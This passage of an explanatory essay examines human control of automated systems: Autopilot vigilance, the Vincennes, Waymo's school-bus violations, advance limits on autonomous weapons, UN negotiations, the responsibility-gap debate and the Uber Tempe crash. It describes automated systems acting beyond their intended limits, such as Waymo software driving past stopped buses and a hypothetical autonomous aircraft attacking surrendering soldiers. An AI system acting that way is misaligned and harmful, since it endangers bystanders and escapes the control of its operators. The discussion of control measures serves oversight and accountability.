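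Attention warnings help, but drivers adapt to them. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who drove just over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on. The cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, and drivers responded within about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. They also learned the pattern of the warnings and did other things between them.

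Drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene. In test-track experiments that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the test car didn't brake. Twenty-one people, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it, although some participants had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

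Even a small doubt would have justified braking, but after half an hour without an error, these drivers apparently had too little doubt to act in time.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by airliners and military aircraft. The crew decided the plane was an F-14 fighter diving to attack, and Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired. All 290 people on board died, as Time reported in *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

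The ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing steadily. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces how the crew came to believe it was descending. Early on, an operator picked up an identification signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the range setting by hand to follow the airliner but had left it on the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody followed this up.

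In the last minute or so, another operator repeatedly reported, sometimes yelling, that the aircraft was losing height, although the read-out at his station should have shown it rising. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which someone certain of a story may reject data that don't fit it. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, also pointed to "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

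The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the correct altitude on a read-out in front of him, but passed on the report without looking. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large displays he used couldn't show altitude in real time. He had refused to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but once it came within about 10 miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

The crew had accurate data from Aegis and misidentified the civilian airliner themselves. Kahn and colleagues describe the case as one in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification, but the investigation doesn't support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

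Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe argued that the aircraft was heading for the ship and not answering warnings, and that Rogers had to protect his crew. The attack on the *Stark* the year before had shown the danger of waiting. By the earlier calculation, though, even an 11% chance that the aircraft was a full airliner would have justified holding fire, and the false report of a descent made that chance look smaller than it was.

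Crowe also recommended looking at a simple fix, a sign on the main display showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Rogers would then have seen this himself instead of relying on two people who already believed they were under attack.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

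A self-driving car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied, and nobody crashed.

The preliminary report doesn't explain the assistant's mistake. The wording may have contributed, since it combined two questions, and "No" could mean either that this wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Passing cars may also have made the bus look inactive, though this is speculation.

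The rule for overruling is reversed here because the car had already stopped and the person's answer released it. Waiting a few more seconds would have done almost no harm, while driving on could have killed a child. Waymo could therefore have the car stay still whenever the person answers "Yes", but move after a "No" only if its own sensors also find no flashing lights or extended arm. Waymo told Senator Markey's office that its software can reject suggestions, but the software didn't reject this one.

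Waymo's school bus recall involved a different failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles whose software could stop for a bus, then calculate that the car was in the way and drive on by itself. The behaviour began with a software release in August 2025. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It finished updating the vehicles on 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

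A week after the update, a NHTSA official asked in an email whether Waymo would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The Austin school district had requested this after documenting 19 violations. Waymo refused the district's request, according to Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Koopman asks what evidence of lawbreaking should make a company suspend operations. A pause near schools for a few hours a day seems easy to justify, because the violations put children at risk, while Waymo would lose some fares and passengers some convenience.

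On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. This doesn't prove that the fix failed, since the period after it may have been longer, and some of the later incidents may have involved a remote worker, as the one in January did. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

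The NTSB's separate investigation can lead only to non-binding recommendations. Its preliminary report of March 2026 did not determine a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

### When people catch errors

People can catch machine errors, sometimes reliably. In the West Point experiment, cadets rarely changed their answers to match wrong AI advice. They had been trained for the task, could see the aircraft themselves and had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Requiring an answer first is easy to copy in other settings. For example, an analyst could classify a building from recent images before seeing the software's label, although this would take longer.

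In a 2019 MIT study by Lex Fridman and colleagues, Tesla owners who had driven about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on seemed to remain fairly vigilant and generally took over in time when the system met a difficult situation. Autopilot needed correcting often at that time, which may have kept the drivers in practice, and a better system that needed fewer corrections would give them less.

This is also a reason to be cautious about the encouraging experiments with cadets. About half of the AI advice in the West Point study was wrong, and the Australian cadets knew that labels could be false. An officer whose software is wrong about one target in 200 has much less reason to be suspicious. Wolfe's baggage results suggest that the officer would miss a larger share of the errors.

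Airports train and test security staff by inserting fictional images of weapons into the X-rays they check. Armed forces could do the same with target reviews by adding known civilian buildings to the queue, with a safeguard so that approving one could never lead to a strike. Waymo could send its remote assistants recorded scenes of school buses with their lights flashing. Both would give people practice and show how many errors they miss. Carmakers can't plant errors for Level 2 drivers on public roads, because each one would be a real hazard.

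## Decisions made before the system is switched on

When people won't have enough time to decide during an attack or a drive, they can decide earlier. A ship's crew with four seconds to respond to a fast missile can't consider much, but the day before, they can spend an hour deciding where the ship's guns may fire by themselves, at what, and for how long. Engineers make a similar choice when they design a car to drive itself only on mapped motorways in dry weather. The people who set these limits have plenty of time, but they have to predict the situation because it hasn't happened yet.

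### Limits on area, time and number of attacks

An autonomous weapon attacks when it detects something that matches a stored description, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a radar. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) points out that the person who switches it on therefore doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) produced the report jointly.

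They recommend combining three kinds of control. Commanders can restrict the weapon's task, target types, area, operating time and effects, and require a way to deactivate it. They can control the surroundings, for example by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. They can also have someone supervise it and intervene, but that depends on a working link, so if the weapon may lose contact, commanders have to rely mostly on the limits set before launch.

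A short formula shows why area and time matter so much:

**Expected encounters = arrivals per square kilometre per hour × area × hours**

Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres for a certain model of tank, and unexpected civilian vehicles turn up at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour. In an hour the weapon will come across one on average, and the chance of at least one is 63% if the vehicles arrive independently. If the commander cuts the search to 4 square kilometres and 15 minutes, the average falls to 0.05 and the chance to about 5%. (The weapon will attack such a vehicle only if its software also mistakes it for a tank.)

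The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, also mentions limits on the number of engagements. Such a limit can stop faulty software from repeating a mistake many times, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely.

Some limits are much easier to enforce automatically than others. A clock can end the mission, a counter can stop the firing, and navigation equipment can keep the weapon inside its area unless an enemy jams or spoofs it. A limit on target type depends on the weapon's recognition software. If that software misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier, an instruction to attack only troop carriers won't protect the bus. Limits on area, time and number still hold when recognition fails, so they are the better safeguard against the errors that are hardest to predict.

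### Which targets to allow

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location, and can lose that status without changing in appearance. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes.

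This restriction keeps a commander's forecast valid for longer, because a tank will almost certainly still be a military vehicle in an hour. It has a real military disadvantage, since it would rule out autonomous attacks on a civilian lorry full of ammunition. It also does not account for a target's surroundings, so someone must still weigh the danger to patients when a tank, which is a military objective by nature, is parked beside a clinic.

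The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected from attack, and either can happen within a second. No forecast made before launch could account for a surrender, so the weapon would have to recognize one by itself. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't pose a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that police forces and armed groups may acquire them.

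### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes recording these decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. People with the authority to command would choose a weapon's permitted actions beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure.

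Before signing one, they would have to use simulations, exercises and trials to learn how the system behaves, until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that they could answer for its use. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests changing the speed of the simulations to suit human attention. Commanders would watch a fast cyber defence in slow motion and a month-long undersea patrol sped up. For a swarm, they would see the results of many test runs with different risks.

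A directive for the tank-hunting weapon might name the tank model, mark the area on a map, allow 15 minutes and two attacks, and state why the commander expects no civilians there. It might also set an expiry time for the permission to launch, since a forecast can go out of date before launch. If the weapon hit a bus, investigators could use the directive to check whether the weapon broke its limits or the commander set bad ones. Devitt notes that the directive may not fully explain behaviour that emerges without anyone designing it, and leaves open whether these systems can be predictable enough.

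The medical analogy is weaker than it looks, because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive exposes other people to risk. A doctor at the bedside can also usually judge whether the patient's situation is the one the directive describes, but a weapon out of contact has only its software to make that check. The proposal is most useful for making someone write down a forecast that would otherwise stay vague.

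### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations.

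The December 2025 draft went into more detail. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through learning during the mission
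- timely deactivation by a person, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both
- use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects

The draft was provisional, and by August the restriction to military objectives by nature had been removed, according to the ICRC. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate said a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The December list is therefore a poor guide to what every government accepted.

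The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the same meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgment, and specifies how people exercise them. In the December phrase, "human" could describe both judgment and control, but the chair put "control" first, so "human" describes only judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean magazine article, reports that wording on human control was dropped. A government could now argue that a software limit counts as control if a person used judgment when setting it.

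Türkiye took a similar position before the adoption. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the text doesn't require constant direct human control and doesn't rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person authorized earlier. Russia's delegate told the September meeting that states should choose their own forms of control.

The chair also recorded that the group distinguishes a particular formation that planners have picked out from a class of targets, much as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does. A weapon that determines for itself which objects in a class to attack still counts as autonomous, even under strict limits.

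Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged the report an incomplete record of the group's progress but a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiations. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

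*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

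*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states agreed to a softened deal to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The accord's legal force is undecided, and any one of the 128 parties can still block it. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want a process outside the convention. That could produce stronger rules faster, but probably without the countries that build most of the weapons.

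No treaty currently sets specific limits on how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long. The general laws of war still apply, and each armed force works out for itself what they require.

### The operational design domain as a decision

A car's operational design domain is also chosen in advance. The manufacturer sets it and has to show that the driving system is safe within it. Regulators can refuse a permit or attach conditions. A robotaxi company can then choose a smaller area or shorter hours, and may change them from day to day. The buyer of a Level 3 car decides only whether to switch the system on when the car offers it.

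Cars detect the edges of the domain in different ways. A map and a position sensor show that the approved motorway ends in two kilometres, and a clock shows that it will soon be dark. Weather is harder to detect. Mercedes-Benz put a moisture sensor in the wheel well of its Level 3 cars to detect a wet road, and software can infer fog from how far away the cameras and lidar can detect objects. These methods can fail without warning. In the Tesla crashes in glare and fog, which involved a Level 2 system, the software often didn't detect that visibility through its cameras was poor.

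If the limit is known well ahead, a Level 3 car can prompt its user to take over, and a driverless taxi can choose another route or reject the trip. In a sudden downpour, the car may have to slow down and look for somewhere to stop, as envisaged in the UN driving rules of June 2026.

A system's operating domain covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list. A robotaxi company might approve a street with traffic lights without considering what its fleet would do if every light in the district went out at once. A good domain therefore also needs a general instruction for conditions nobody listed, which for a car can usually be to slow down or stop.

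### School hours in Austin

Time of day is an ordinary part of an operational design domain. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while school buses were picking up and dropping off children, until the cars could pass buses legally. This would have narrowed the cars' domain. Waymo refused, though it could have made the change by adjusting when and where it sent cars, without waiting for better software.

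The district could only ask the company to limit its taxis' hours, because Texas has barred local governments from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. A 2025 law gave the state's motor vehicle department power to authorize and suspend driverless commercial services, and the federal regulator can pursue a recall over a safety defect, but neither power is a quick way to change taxi hours in one city. In practice, the company decided whether to accept a limit that would have cost it money.

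Waymo had some claim to decide, since it knew far more about its software than the district did. Another argument against letting every district write its own rules is that a taxi might cross several districts in one trip. But human drivers already cope with school-zone speed limits that vary from street to street and apply only at certain hours, and a computer with a map should be able to do this more easily.

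Keeping cars away from school buildings would have missed many of the stops, because buses collect children along their whole routes, often far from a school. A citywide pause would have covered every stop but also taken taxis off roads with no buses. The district could instead have supplied its routes and timetables, and Waymo could have kept its cars off those streets at those times.

A sensible rule might let a local body impose a short, narrow pause after repeated violations, and let the state extend or lift it based on the evidence. The district knows when and where children board, and a wrongly imposed pause would do little harm. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic the roles were reversed, with the supplier asking for limits and the customer rejecting them. In both disputes, the side that wanted a limit could not impose it on the other.

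### When conditions change

An advance decision is only as good as the forecast it relies on, and some forecasts go out of date much faster than others. Most road layouts stay the same for months. Roadworks can appear overnight, but a company can update its map and send the change to every car. The positions of pedestrians and vehicles change by the second, so nobody tries to predict them individually in advance, and the car's sensors track them throughout the drive.

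On a battlefield, the facts that matter most may change within minutes. Families may flee along a road that was empty at dawn, or an ambulance may arrive in response to the first strike. The weapon often can't detect that the forecast has failed, because it is designed to detect tanks, not returning civilians. An enemy who learns the weapon's limits can also exploit them by hiding tanks until the search time runs out or moving them next to a hospital. Commanders therefore have reason to keep the limits secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

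Operators can cancel an outdated decision if the order reaches the system. A robotaxi company can call its whole fleet off the road, and a car that misses the message can still stop by itself. A commander can recall a drone only while the radio link works. The December UN draft accepted self-deactivation as an alternative to cancellation, so a weapon that nobody could recall might comply if it switched itself off at the end of its mission. Self-deactivation limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't let anyone correct the mistake.

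Designers could instead make the weapon's permission expire every few minutes unless someone renews it. Jamming would then end the attack rather than prevent anyone from stopping it. An enemy with a good jammer could defeat every such weapon, so armed forces will be reluctant to accept the idea. Expiring permission seems most reasonable where civilians are likely to appear, and least necessary over open sea.

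### Is a limit the same as a judgment?

Critics object that setting limits in advance is no substitute for judging each attack. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and to take precautions. Someone who has approved "tanks in this area" hasn't weighed the value of hitting a particular tank against the danger to people beside it, and may not know anyone is there. Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes, argued in 2012 that whoever verifies targets and starts an attack must be well informed and have enough time to deliberate.

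Devitt replies that careful reasoning can't be sped up, so in a fast fight it has to happen beforehand or not at all. Defenders of advance limits can add that commanders have long approved artillery barrages without judging each shell. This reply is convincing for missile defence, since an incoming missile carries no civilians and a slow decision may kill the defending crew.

The artillery comparison works less well for a weapon that searches for targets. Shells land roughly where the gunners aimed, usually within a minute or two, while a searching weapon may choose among objects that weren't there when the commander gave approval. Deciding earlier gives the commander more time to think but no knowledge of those objects.

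The tighter the limits on a weapon's search, the better a commander can predict its effects before launch. A commander who has just watched live video of four square kilometres and allows a 15-minute search there for tanks knows almost as much as one who approves a single strike, but one who allows a week-long search of a whole province knows much less. Boulanin and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in an attack. Before launch, a commander should therefore be able to state how much civilian harm to expect and what that estimate is based on. If the commander can't do so because nobody knows who will be in the area, the limits are too wide.

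## Who is responsible when the decision is shared

A commander who sets the limits for an autonomous weapon relies on engineers to make its recognition software work, and the engineers can't know exactly where the commander will use the weapon. If it kills the wrong people, each may honestly say that the other made the crucial mistake. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether nobody is to blame for some of these deaths, and courts and armed forces have had to decide what to do about actual cases.

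### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns keeps changing, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
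3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for it.
4. Giving up such machines isn't realistic, so society has to face harms for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias argues that the driver of an ordinary car is responsible for a crash if the brakes work as the manual describes, but not if they suddenly fail. A learning machine is different, in Matthias's view, because no manual for it can stay accurate.

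Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make choices they didn't foresee. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose this attack, and blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine becomes more independent. Punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow adds a premise from just war theory, that someone must be justly answerable for deaths in war, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

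The weak step in Matthias's argument is the inference that someone who can't predict a particular act also can't control the risk. The owner of a vicious dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is still to blame for letting it loose in a playground. Similarly, a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians can be held responsible for taking that risk.

This reply doesn't cover a commander who tested the weapon and set tight limits but was unlucky. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the same is true when a careful soldier makes an honest mistake, and few people conclude that sending soldiers to war is unethical. Sparrow could answer that a soldier, unlike a machine, is at least capable of deserving blame.

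*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a philosophical survey, argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The second claim is easier to accept on the road, where an insurer can compensate a victim even if no one is at fault, than in war, where people chose to use lethal force.

Another way to fill the gap is the "blank check" responsibility that Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The main benefit may be that a sensible general, asked to sign for 10,000 drones, would first demand good tests and narrow limits, much as Devitt's advance control directives require. The general might still look like a scapegoat if one of the drones hit a clinic.

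The responsibility gap between people is at least as serious as the one between people and learning machines. Even without a learning machine, a chain of people who each act reasonably on what the previous person told them can still approve an attack on a school.

### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

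A system can meet one condition without the other. A landmine meets the tracing condition, because its harm is easy to trace to the officer who laid it, but it doesn't respond to the reasons not to kill a child who steps on it. A driverless car might avoid every child and still fail the tracing condition if nobody at the company understood why it avoided them or when it would stop doing so.

Neither condition requires the responsible person to be the last one to act. This is an advantage over rules that only require a person to press a button, because investigators can look for the engineer or manager who determined the outcome months earlier.

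The conditions are harder to apply when people want different things. A passenger in a hurry and a pedestrian at the kerb give a car conflicting reasons, and somebody has to choose between them. Understanding is also a matter of degree, and someone can have it without the power to act on it. The American analyst who noticed the changes at the Minab school in 2019 understood the problem better than anyone who approved the strike, but couldn't correct the target database.

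### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In a 2019 paper, she used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a human operator with little control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

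One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and much of the public discussion was about their errors.

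The operators in these cases made mistakes, but Elish's complaint is that their share of the blame was larger than their share of control. A rough check is whether the person had the authority, information and time that a human decision point requires. Someone who lacked any of these was probably a crumple zone, but someone who had all three and looked away is harder to excuse.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

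On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, published a reconstruction in 2019:

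| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
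| 1.5 | Other object | Partly in the car's path, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The alarm sounds and the car starts to slow |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

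The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Engineers had added this delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually.

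The car was travelling at about 43 mph when the delay began. If it had braked immediately at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached Herzberg at about 15 mph instead of 39, and she might have been out of its path by then. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

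The alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for Vasquez to make any decision. She could have seen the road without an alarm, but she was streaming a television talent show on her phone and looked down until about a second before the impact. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages. She touched the steering wheel just before the car hit Herzberg, and braked just after.

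Vasquez therefore only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had the authority to brake and probably would have had enough time if she had been watching. But her failure was predictable from research on how people monitor for long periods, such as Mackworth's experiments. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the video it recorded of its drivers.

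The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of safeguards against complacency as contributing causes, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited where Herzberg crossed, her impairment by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Vasquez was the only party charged with a crime. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the decision because the local prosecutor had a conflict of interest, found no basis for criminal liability for Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

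Proving that one person looked at a phone is much easier than proving that a group of engineers and managers were criminally negligent. Still, the people who chose the one-second delay had months to think about it and knew what it did. For that part of the crash, the tracing condition points to them rather than Vasquez.

The safety driver's conviction could not make the software safer. Before the NTSB finished its report, Uber had removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on and gone back to two people per car. Those changes followed the crash, the suspension of Uber's testing and a public investigation, all of which affected the company directly.

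### The military chain

American doctrine divides targeting into six phases, from setting the commander's objectives to assessing the attack afterward. Just Security places the likely failure at Minab in the second phase, target development, when staff have to confirm that an object is a lawful target. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the wrong label, but doctrine requires Central Command's targeting officers to use current data and consult all intelligence sources, not just accept a label from a database.

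Responsibility for software is harder to place. In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) explains that military planners choose which datasets a system like Maven uses, and that such systems can flag old data and prompt staff to verify it. Bo argues that if AI was involved and someone set it up badly, the bad setup would itself violate the duty to take precautions. This puts the responsibility on the user, but the supplier usually decides whether a warning about old data is on by default and whether an officer can dismiss it with one click.

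American courts give military suppliers strong protection from liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The last requirement gives suppliers a reason to report dangers they know about, but little reason to look for others.

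Lawyers and commanders come near the end of the chain. A 2026 article in The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal officer who has 30 of those seconds to advise. It finds that published Australian doctrine doesn't set a standard for this decision, and suggests that the lawyer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and where the data came from. These are good questions, but 30 seconds is enough to answer them only if someone has already checked the evidence and the source of the data.

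The state is responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, but victims can rarely enforce that responsibility. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because American law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without admitting legal liability.

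### Why mistakes seldom lead to prosecution

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, so the duty is much stricter for a building that has stood for decades than for a rocket launcher about to move. Just Security finds the Minab strike hard to reconcile with this standard because the target was fixed and its use was easy to check.

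The duty also continues during an attack. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal moved the children to a prayer room, which the second then hit. If officers could have stopped or redirected the later missiles, they may have had another decision point and failed to use it. If they had programmed all three to arrive in quick succession, they had ruled out that chance beforehand, and it matters whether they considered leaving time between strikes to look at the compound.

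Breaking this duty makes an attack unlawful, but it doesn't make anyone a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects. An officer who believes that a school is a barracks doesn't have that intention, even if the belief is careless. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, though it accepts much of the law it is based on.

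Bo is less willing to rule out a crime. Bo writes that a failure to verify is not a war crime by itself, but that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue otherwise. The argument for recklessness is plausible, because in 2003 a UN tribunal, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. But inferring intent from carelessness goes too far, since people who never looked at a new photograph may not have suspected that children were inside.

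Later reporting somewhat strengthens the case against senior commanders. If they bypassed the alerts about old intelligence, as Cohen's sources told CNN, they knew of a general risk and accepted it. They could still say they had no reason to doubt this particular building.

Command responsibility makes military commanders liable if they knew, or should have known, that forces under their control were committing crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. (Just Security applies a stricter test of conscious disregard, which the Rome Statute uses for civilian superiors.) The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, so it does not apply if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake.

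This limit matters more for autonomous weapons because a drone can't commit a crime, so a commander can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to launch the drone was criminal, which would require evidence of what the commander knew about the weapon and the area.

A more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, for which negligence can be enough. Just Security considers it the best fit for Minab, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out. The article applies only to people in uniform, so it wouldn't cover a civilian analyst or a software engineer. The prosecutor would also have to identify a specific person, which is difficult when the duty to update a record belonged to several offices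 over ten years.

Past cases usually ended in administrative punishment. After an American aircraft destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others for the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

This restraint is defensible because officers who expected prison for every wrong target might hide their errors or refuse attacks that would save lives. But the argument for sparing people who make honest mistakes is persuasive only if the institution finds out what went wrong and corrects it.

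### What has followed the Minab strike

The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general, whom it hasn't named, from outside Central Command, according to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. But the general's report went to Central Command, so the command that ran the war has controlled the release of findings about its own strike.

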